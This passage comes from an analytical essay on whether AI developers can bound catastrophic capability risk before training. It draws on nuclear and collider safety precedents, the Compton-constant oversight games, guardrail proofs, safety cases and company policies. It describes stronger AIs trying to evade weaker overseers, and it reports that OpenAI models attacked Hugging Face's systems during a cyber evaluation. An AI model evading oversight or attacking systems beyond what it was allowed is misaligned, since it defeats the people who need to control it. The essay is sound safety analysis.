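The yield was 2.5 times the prediction. An error of that size would have exceeded the margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV in the atmospheric calculation, but not the margin of 60 at 3 MeV. Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, while Konopinski and his co-authors tried to overstate the danger. But overstating the reactions in a calculation does not protect against leaving one out. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also omitted a reaction: neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission happened not to matter for ignition.

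### The evidence from cosmic rays

Particle colliders have raised similar fears. Physicists reviewed the dangers before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008. They examined whether collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the earth, produce a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself, or cause empty space to collapse into a more stable state.

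The reviewers had theoretical reasons to dismiss all three, and they could also point to a natural experiment, because cosmic rays hit the earth at very high energies. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision at full design energy, and many have more. The LHC's safety group estimated in 2008 that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the earth alone.

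If n independent trials produce no disaster, the chance of disaster per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100,000 programmes, the upper limit is 3 in 100,000 per programme. Including collisions with other planets and stars makes the limit far lower. This argument doesn't need a complete list of reactions, because any possible reaction has already had the chance to occur in nature.

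The evidence has two weak points. The first is that a cosmic-ray collision throws its products forward at great speed, so a tiny black hole might pass straight through the earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such objects and have survived for a very long time. The second is that nobody could observe the earth's destruction, so people would find that their planet had survived however great the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom (2005) avoided this problem by using the date at which the earth formed. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded that a natural disaster of this kind has a chance of less than about one in a billion a year.

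AI developers have no comparable record. Even if 100 earlier models at least as capable as the planned one had caused no catastrophe, the same rule would lower the upper limit only to 3% per model. A model more capable than all its predecessors has no such record.

### When the argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg studied what a very small calculated risk is worth in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An expert who calculates a probability really gives the probability on the condition that the argument is sound. The argument can fail because of a mistake in the underlying theory, in the way the model applies that theory, or in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

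P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Suppose the calculation gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total is ten thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The table varies one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk if sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
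|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| A more precise calculation | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| A second, independent argument | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A disaster that was implausible anyway | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

An independent argument helps a great deal, while a thousandfold improvement in the calculation makes no difference. The collider reviews were strong because the cosmic-ray argument could hold even if the theoretical one failed. Two arguments that share an assumption help much less, because one mistake can invalidate both.

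P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) are judgements, and people can disagree about them by factors of a thousand, but the formula is still a useful check on a developer's reasoning. Suppose a developer calculates that the large run can't reach a capability threshold and gives that argument a 5% chance of being flawed. If a flaw would leave a 10% chance that the model crosses the threshold, the total chance of crossing it is at least 0.5%. The calculation is worth doing because it cuts the chance from 10% to about 0.5%, but it can't justify a claim that the chance is one in a billion.

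If the small run would have a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold without the bound, then with the same 5% chance of a flaw, the total chance might be 5 × 10⁻⁸. Most of the reassurance would then come from what people already know about small models.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate the risk of losing control before they build superintelligent systems, as the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Tegmark and colleagues define the Compton constant as the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends in loss of control of the earth. They estimate that it is above 90%.

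The evidence comes from games in which a weaker AI model oversees a stronger one that tries to get past it. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player who is g points behind wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player a 9% chance of winning. The researchers fitted separate curves for overseers and their opponents, because general ability helps more in some games than in others. They estimated that, at a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game.

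These results imply a 90% chance of losing control of the earth only if the stronger system tries to escape, its overseer is about 400 Elo points behind, and nothing else stops it if the overseer fails. Real oversight must also resemble the harder games more than the debates, where the failure rate was about 48%. The size of the gap matters just as much, since under the plain Elo formula an overseer 100 points behind wins 36% of the time. The Compton constant is therefore a conditional forecast that varies with what developers do, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

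### Bounding harm under uncertainty

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tried to derive an upper limit on the probability of harm. They imagine a predictor with many theories of how the world works. It assigns each theory τ a starting weight P(τ), called its prior, and uses Bayes' rule to update the weights as it receives data D. Before an AI agent takes an action x, a guardrail estimates how likely x is to cause harm.

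The answer depends on the true theory, τ*, which nobody knows. However, evidence generated by the true theory seldom counts heavily against it. For any small number δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the weight of τ* never falls below δP(τ*). The guardrail can therefore search among all the theories that still have at least that much weight, find the one that predicts the most harm, and block the action if the prediction is too high. Because the predictor's overall estimate of harm is a weighted average that includes τ*, it also follows that

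P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, D) / (δP(τ*))

This bound is valid but conservative. Suppose the true theory started with a weight of one in a million and the developer accepts a 1% chance that the guarantee fails. To ensure that the true risk of an action is below 1%, the predictor's overall estimate of that risk must be below 10⁻¹⁰. When data are scarce, they will rarely rule out every theory that predicts disaster, so the guardrail will block almost everything.

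The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list, that somebody has defined harm in a form the predictor can use, and that the predictor calculates the weights exactly. The last assumption fails for any realistic set of theories because there are too many to go through, so a developer would have to train a neural network to approximate the answer.

### A theorem about dangerous predictors

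In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a system that uses a network to estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true. The system treats most of its training text as evidence that somebody claimed something, so the network learns to explain people's goals instead of imitating them. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the probability of a chosen harmful event, H, by too much. The paper tries to bound the chance that training produces a network that might underestimate harm in just the cases where the guardrail needs an accurate estimate.

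Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. If the background chance of H is 1% and A_safe is 0.1, a dangerous predictor is one that raises the chance above about 1.1%. The theorem holds at every step of training:

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

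Both terms on the right refer to loss bands, which are groups of predictors whose answers are, overall, about equally far from those of an exact Bayesian calculation.

- R_shell describes networks before training, when their weights are random. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band.
- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

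If at most one predictor in 10¹² is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. The proof only applies this multiplication to each band and averages the results. The difficult part is showing that the initial share and the multiplier are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either of them directly.

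They argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it misjudges 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

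Independence is a poor assumption here, as it was in LeCun's argument about long answers. Neural networks generalise, so a single learned tendency to underrate emotional harm could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a thousand had that tendency, R_shell would be at least 10⁻³. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem in an appendix, where it notes that dangerous predictors may be common if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary widely with little effect on its loss.

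Measuring R_shell would also be very hard. A network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so we would learn practically nothing about the low-loss bands where training ends up by drawing random networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest that testers search for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if testers found none.

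The argument for a small C_bad depends on training never favouring a predictor because of what its answers would bring about after release. Bengio and colleagues express this rule as a symmetry. If heads and tails are swapped in all future coin flips, where both are equally likely beforehand, training must treat the relabelled predictors exactly as it treated the originals. A process that rewarded answers for making heads come up would break this symmetry. Without such a reward, training does not directly select for the rare dangerous predictors, though it could still favour them by accident.

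This rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on the results of a model's actions, which developers use heavily in post-training. The theorem therefore wouldn't cover the large run if the developer trained the model in the usual way.

The theorem also measures danger by the exact Bayesian calculation, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, a predictor can count as safe and still cause harm. Another condition is that the exact calculation would itself be safe behind the guardrail. This isn't guaranteed, because many releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

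The theorem has the advantage of applying however capable the predictor is. It concerns harm that originates in the predictor's own errors. It identifies two quantities for researchers to study, but developers can't yet use it to calculate a numerical bound.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader programme with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a probability, for example that an electricity grid controller has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout in a year. If the verifier checks every action, the developer doesn't need to predict the system's abilities before training, although someone who steals the weights could run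 them without the verifier.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have, and accurate data about the people exposed to it. Dickson doubts that advanced AI will remove these obstacles soon.

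Supporters can answer that the world model may include uncertainty and make cautious assumptions, as LA-602 did about the size of nitrogen nuclei. That answer is good for a grid controller, because engineers know the equipment and can measure how it behaves, but much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. In terms of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, a verified proof nearly eliminates arithmetic mistakes but leaves the chance that the world model is wrong, the kind of error behind Castle Bravo.

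### Quantitative risk models

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation usually estimate risk by dividing an accident into steps and estimating each one. Barrett, Murray and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which appeared in December 2025. They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. In simplified form, each one calculates

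expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on hacking tests such as Cybench. The researchers also asked language models to answer as experts. They combined the estimates by simulation, drawing a value for each factor thousands of times to get a range of outcomes.

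In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $3 million of damage with each success, so the expected harm is $30 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected harm rises to $120 million a year.

A calculation that bounds the probability of catastrophe is more informative than a capability threshold because it accounts for how many people would misuse an ability and what would happen if they did. It also makes disagreements easier to locate, since critics can challenge one factor at a time. Developers' arguments for low risk rely more on tests and safeguards than on such calculations.

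However, the result is a forecast, and errors in its four factors multiply. Suppose each factor could be three times too low. If the errors are independent, the combined error is typically about ninefold, but if all four factors are three times too low, the true harm is 81 times the estimate. A cautious developer could use the highest plausible value for each factor, but would still miss any type of attack that the models leave out.

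Using such a model before training also means predicting the planned model's test scores, and the published forecast for Cybench was too low. As scores approach 100%, a test stops distinguishing a model that just passes it from one that is far more capable. The experts would then have to estimate the risk from a planned model without a score that reflects how much more capable it is.

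## Bounds as evidence in safety cases

Developers can combine a bounding calculation with tests, safeguards and expert judgement in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did. A bound belongs in the inability argument, the part meant to show that the model isn't capable of the harm in question.

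### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the standard form of this argument. The claim is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To support it, a developer has to establish that:

1. A red team (testers who play the part of attackers) has worked out how users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
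2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, such that a model which can't do the tasks can't carry out those strategies either.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks need.
5. The model will remain incapable throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real users and the model would be.

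Clymer and colleagues expect the last point to be difficult. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task, so the developer has to argue that nobody else will do much better, or promise to reassess the model as scaffolding improves.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) present a safety case template for hacking. They describe how a model could contribute to a cyberattack, derive proxy tasks from those descriptions, decide how to test the model on the tasks, and use the results to argue that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the template relies mainly on tests because current models are too opaque for anyone to prove how they will behave.

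Both versions therefore need a finished model. Without one, nobody can carry out the tests in steps 3 and 4.

### Making the claim before training

Clymer and colleagues mention that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Deciding whether to continue is easier than deciding whether to start, because a partly trained model already exists. Before training begins, a calculation or an assumption has to replace every step in the safety case that depends on the model's behaviour.

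| Part of the argument | With a finished model | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful strategies | The red team tries them on the model | The red team has to imagine what a more capable model would make possible |
| Proxy tasks | The model attempts them | A calculation limits the score that any allowed recipe could reach |
| Elicitation | Testers fine-tune the model and see whether it improves | The developer leaves a margin for gains after pretraining |
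| Reliability of the method | Testers check that fine-tuning brings out abilities they know the model has | The developer checks how often similar limits held for earlier models |
| Period covered | Starts with internal use or release | Starts with the first day of training |

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families. Three require the trained model: tests, studies of its internal mechanisms and experience from its use. Before training, a developer has only comparisons with other models, expert judgement, formal proof and calculations based on a model of the system.

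They also distinguish demonstrative, comparative and risk-based arguments, among others. A true bound would give a demonstrative argument, in which the conclusion follows from the premises. But the calculations available before training mostly support comparative arguments, such as that the planned model resembles earlier ones that turned out to be safe. Lee and colleagues doubt that classical engineering arguments are enough for AI, because a model's capabilities are "not engineered line by line but discovered after training".

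A risk-based argument compares the probability of harm with an acceptable level. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. In the earlier example of a possibly flawed argument, the large run had at least a 0.5% chance of crossing a capability threshold despite the calculation. A safety case could still meet the 0.1% limit if at most one in five crossings led to a catastrophe, but the developer would need separate evidence for that, such as tests of its safeguards.

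### Anthropic's compute buffers

Anthropic came close to using compute in this way. The first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, required tests to show that a model would stay below the next threshold even if the company scaled it up to six times the effective compute.

The company couldn't do this reliably. In an October 2024 note, still published with the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that its techniques weren't capable of "giving confident buffer predictions". In one domain it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

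Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), used effective compute mainly to decide when to test. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it met either of two conditions:

- Its performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last comprehensive assessment.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

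If neither applied, the model needed no further testing. The company used calendar time for elicitation because it had no good way to measure how much improvements in elicitation were worth.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic asked whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If the model was far enough from the threshold, the company could deploy it and continue scaling under the existing safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is sensible, but the exception leaves surprising advances out of E, the set of elicitation methods covered. Such advances, including distillation from DeepSeek's R1, often defeat a bound.

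Anthropic also used an easier ability as a proxy for harder ones. To rule out its two thresholds for automated AI research, it was enough to show that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This is a good way to build in a margin, as long as models become able to do the easier tasks before they can automate research.

The margin shrank as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two research thresholds, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not rely on the capability assessment alone.

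Two weeks later, version 3.0 rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed goals for its safety work. Capability thresholds remain, and Anthropic revised two of them in April and May. But the emphasis has moved from whether each new model stays below a threshold to how much risk the company's models pose together. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

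In August 2026, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its risk report from that month lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation. METR reviewed the risk report's part on misalignment in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

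METR's conclusion is essentially an inability argument, so such arguments still matter for leading models. But METR assessed models that already existed. If limited ability is the main reason for low risk, Anthropic has to make the case again for each new model, and the case gets weaker as the models become more capable.

### When OpenAI learned about Astra

OpenAI's experience with Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, is a useful test of how much warning a developer gets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach a High threshold, and also during development for models that reach a Critical threshold, regardless of release plans. A warning that a model may reach Critical therefore has to come early enough for the developer to safeguard the training run.

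For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The main events all took place in 2026:

- In February, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.
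- On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests "over the past few days" had led the company to conclude the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
- On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
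- On August 28, the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had paused.
- On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

None of the three announcements mentions a prediction from before training that Astra might become Critical. The company found out by testing the model when it was already using it in its internal work. It extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools only after that, so the stricter safeguards were not in place for some of the development they were meant to protect.

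The warning did come in time for later models. OpenAI held back larger runs for future versions of Astra while it improved security and gathered evidence about alignment. Tests of one model can therefore give advance warning about the next.

OpenAI had more notice of an earlier transition, to the High threshold for biology. In June 2025, as its models approached that threshold, it described the safeguards it was preparing. In cybersecurity, only six months passed between the first model treated as High and the discovery that Astra might be Critical, and those two data points are a poor basis for a forecast.

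Testing Astra wasn't straightforward either. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so the test could no longer measure the full extent of its ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in browsers. In expert-led tests, which provided stronger evidence, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer.

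### Safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, although OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

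*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the technical part of OpenAI's guidelines covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should repair faulty training environments, isolate the model from other systems and pause the run automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. None of these measures depends on a calculated limit on what the model can do. Isolation and monitoring support the claim that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. Alignment training supports the claim that the model wouldn't cause harm even if it could, which they call a trustworthiness argument.

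The review process could still help with bounds. Someone from another team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Clymer and colleagues recommended something similar in 2024, with outside experts writing a "risk case" against the developer. A critic of a bounding calculation would help most by looking for a training recipe or elicitation method that the developer left out.

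In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, gives one reason to be wary of capability limits. Scaffolding and elicitation keep improving, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

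### What European rules ask for

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes how OpenAI meets the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

Under the Code, a company has to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

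During development, companies run light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose in advance, which they may define by training compute, time or stage of development. They must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the European market. The Code doesn't require them to prove before training that a model will lack a dangerous capability.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The large run falls below the European compute threshold, so these duties would probably not apply to it.

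### A safety case for each run

Suppose a developer wants to show before training that neither example run will produce a model that meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The argument holds only if four claims are all true.

| Claim | Evidence for the small run | Evidence for the large run | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run will stay within its planned size, data and compute | Training code and records from the chips | The same | Nobody extends the run later |
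| The ability needs far more compute | GPT-3 lacked it with about 260,000 times as much | Llama 3.1 70B lacked it with about the same amount | Better training methods haven't closed the gap |
| Gains after pretraining won't make up the difference | The gap is about 67 times the largest gain in Davidson and colleagues' review | Nobody knows how large the gap is | Future techniques resemble present ones |
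| Nobody will add the ability from outside | People can check the data and keep the model away from stronger ones | The data are too large to read, and a general assistant uses many tools | The weights stay secure |

For the small run, we can make the comparison deliberately harsh. Take its 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and multiply by 3,900, the highest gain in Davidson and colleagues' review. Then multiply by another 100 for better training methods since GPT-3, which is more than Gundlach and colleagues found for small models over eleven years:

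1.2 × 10¹⁸ × 3,900 × 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The result is about 1.5 times the compute of GPT-3, which was far below the Critical threshold in 2020. The developer can also cite the many existing models of this size and how little such a model can store. These reasons are partly independent, so a mistake in one wouldn't ruin the whole case.

Even this isn't a proof. The weights can hold 200 megabytes. A fuzzer, a program that looks for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs, can fit in a few megabytes, and no theorem prevents 200 megabytes of weights from containing a much better tool. The developer is claiming that the planned training won't produce such weights, and the evidence for that is experience with small models.

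The fourth claim also needs care, because a small model that can pass every question to a stronger one could meet the threshold without any relevant ability of its own. The safety case has to rule out both this arrangement and training on a stronger model's answers. Doing so is manageable for a run with only 2 billion tokens of data and a narrow use.

The case for the large run fails at the second claim. The best comparison is Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and released in July 2024. If the large run started in December 2026 and the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months, better methods would have cut that compute by a factor of about 12. The run would then be equivalent to one of 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2024 methods, twice the compute of the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Heim and Koessler's range of 5 to 20 for later improvements raises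 this to between 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That range is somewhat too high, because Llama's own post-training already included some of these improvements. Few if any models trained with 2024 methods used that much compute, so the developer has almost nothing to compare the planned model with.

The developer also can't rely on an estimate of how much compute the ability needs. Nobody has a lower limit, and McCandlish's disclosure that some frontier Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP makes a very high one hard to defend. Without that limit, the developer can't judge the third claim either, because they can't tell how large a gain would be too much. The large run might well be harmless, especially with an old recipe and little post-training, but that forecast doesn't rule out the ability.

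### Proof, screen or trigger

A bound therefore works least well as a proof of safety for the models people worry about most. Developers and regulators can also use the same calculations to decide which training runs need scrutiny, or to trigger tests during training. Both uses can tolerate some mistakes.

Unlike a proof, a screen can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models. Suppose developers plan 1,000 training runs in a year, 5 of which would produce a dangerous model. A screen based on compute flags 50 runs, including 4 of the dangerous ones. The missed run would disprove a claim that every unflagged run is safe, but the screen has still caught most of the dangerous runs and left only 50 to evaluate fully. If regulators also tested a random tenth of the other 950 runs, they would do 95 more evaluations and have a one-in-ten chance of catching the fifth dangerous model.

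The legal compute thresholds are screens of this kind. A better screen would also check for known exceptions, such as training data that include biological sequences or a stronger model's outputs. A screen can also include tests that require few resources. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, starts with preliminary evaluations of this sort.

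A trigger requires an estimate of the earliest point at which an ability might appear. If the developer of the large run thinks that hacking ability could reach the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, it might schedule tests at 5 × 10²³, 1 × 10²⁴, 2 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at the end of the run. An estimate that is too low leads to some unnecessary tests, while one that is too high could let the ability appear before the first test.

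A trigger works only if the developer pauses the run during testing or tests very quickly. On ten thousand H100s, the large run takes two weeks and reaches the first test after about 28 hours. If testing took a week and training continued, the run would have used seven times as much compute by the time the results came in as it had when the test began.

A model partway through training can also look weaker than it is, because it has not yet had the smaller updates made at the end of pretraining, or any post-training. To test the model fairly, the developer would have to copy it, put the copy through a short version of both, and test the copy. This is affordable, but it adds to the delay.

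### Can testing at every step replace bounds?

Many developers would say that they don't need a bound before training because they can scale up in modest steps, test each model, and strengthen their safeguards when the results warrant it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Anthropic defended this approach in its 2025 policy, arguing that nobody can anticipate the right safeguards for models far beyond the current frontier.

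The case for working step by step is strong. A test of a real model reflects better algorithms, better data and current post-training, whereas anyone calculating a compute bound has to guess at their effects. Predicting the next model from the current one also requires much less extrapolation than predicting a finished system from general principles. Astra partly supports this view, since OpenAI's tests led the company to hold back larger runs until it had better safeguards.

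However, a company that tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute is already assuming a kind of bound, because it assumes that no ability can go from clearly safe to dangerous within that increase. OpenAI's original 2023 framework called for tests at least every doubling, which suggests that the right interval wasn't obvious. Research on small language models has found that learning from examples in the prompt can emerge over about a fivefold increase in compute, so most of such a change could happen between two of Anthropic's tests. A post-training factor of 5, the bottom of Heim and Koessler's range, would also use up most of the old sixfold buffer.

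Tests can be dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. A developer therefore needs adequate containment before it measures a model's capabilities, and it has to base that containment on a prior estimate of what the model might do.

The strongest reason to calculate ahead is that safeguards take time to build. OpenAI spent three weeks strengthening its controls between its first warning about Astra and the restart of the large run. Protecting weights against a foreign state would take much longer. Suppose it takes a year, and that each year the compute in a company's training runs triples while better algorithms multiply effective compute by nearly three again. To start in time, the company has to know whether a model with about eight times the effective compute of its present one could need that protection.

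With step-by-step testing, developers therefore only have to defend the much smaller claim that a known recipe, with known post-training, won't become dangerous within the next increase in scale. They can check such claims against their own earlier models and count how often those claims were wrong. Preparing safeguards a year ahead still requires a longer forecast, which tests of the current model can inform but not replace.
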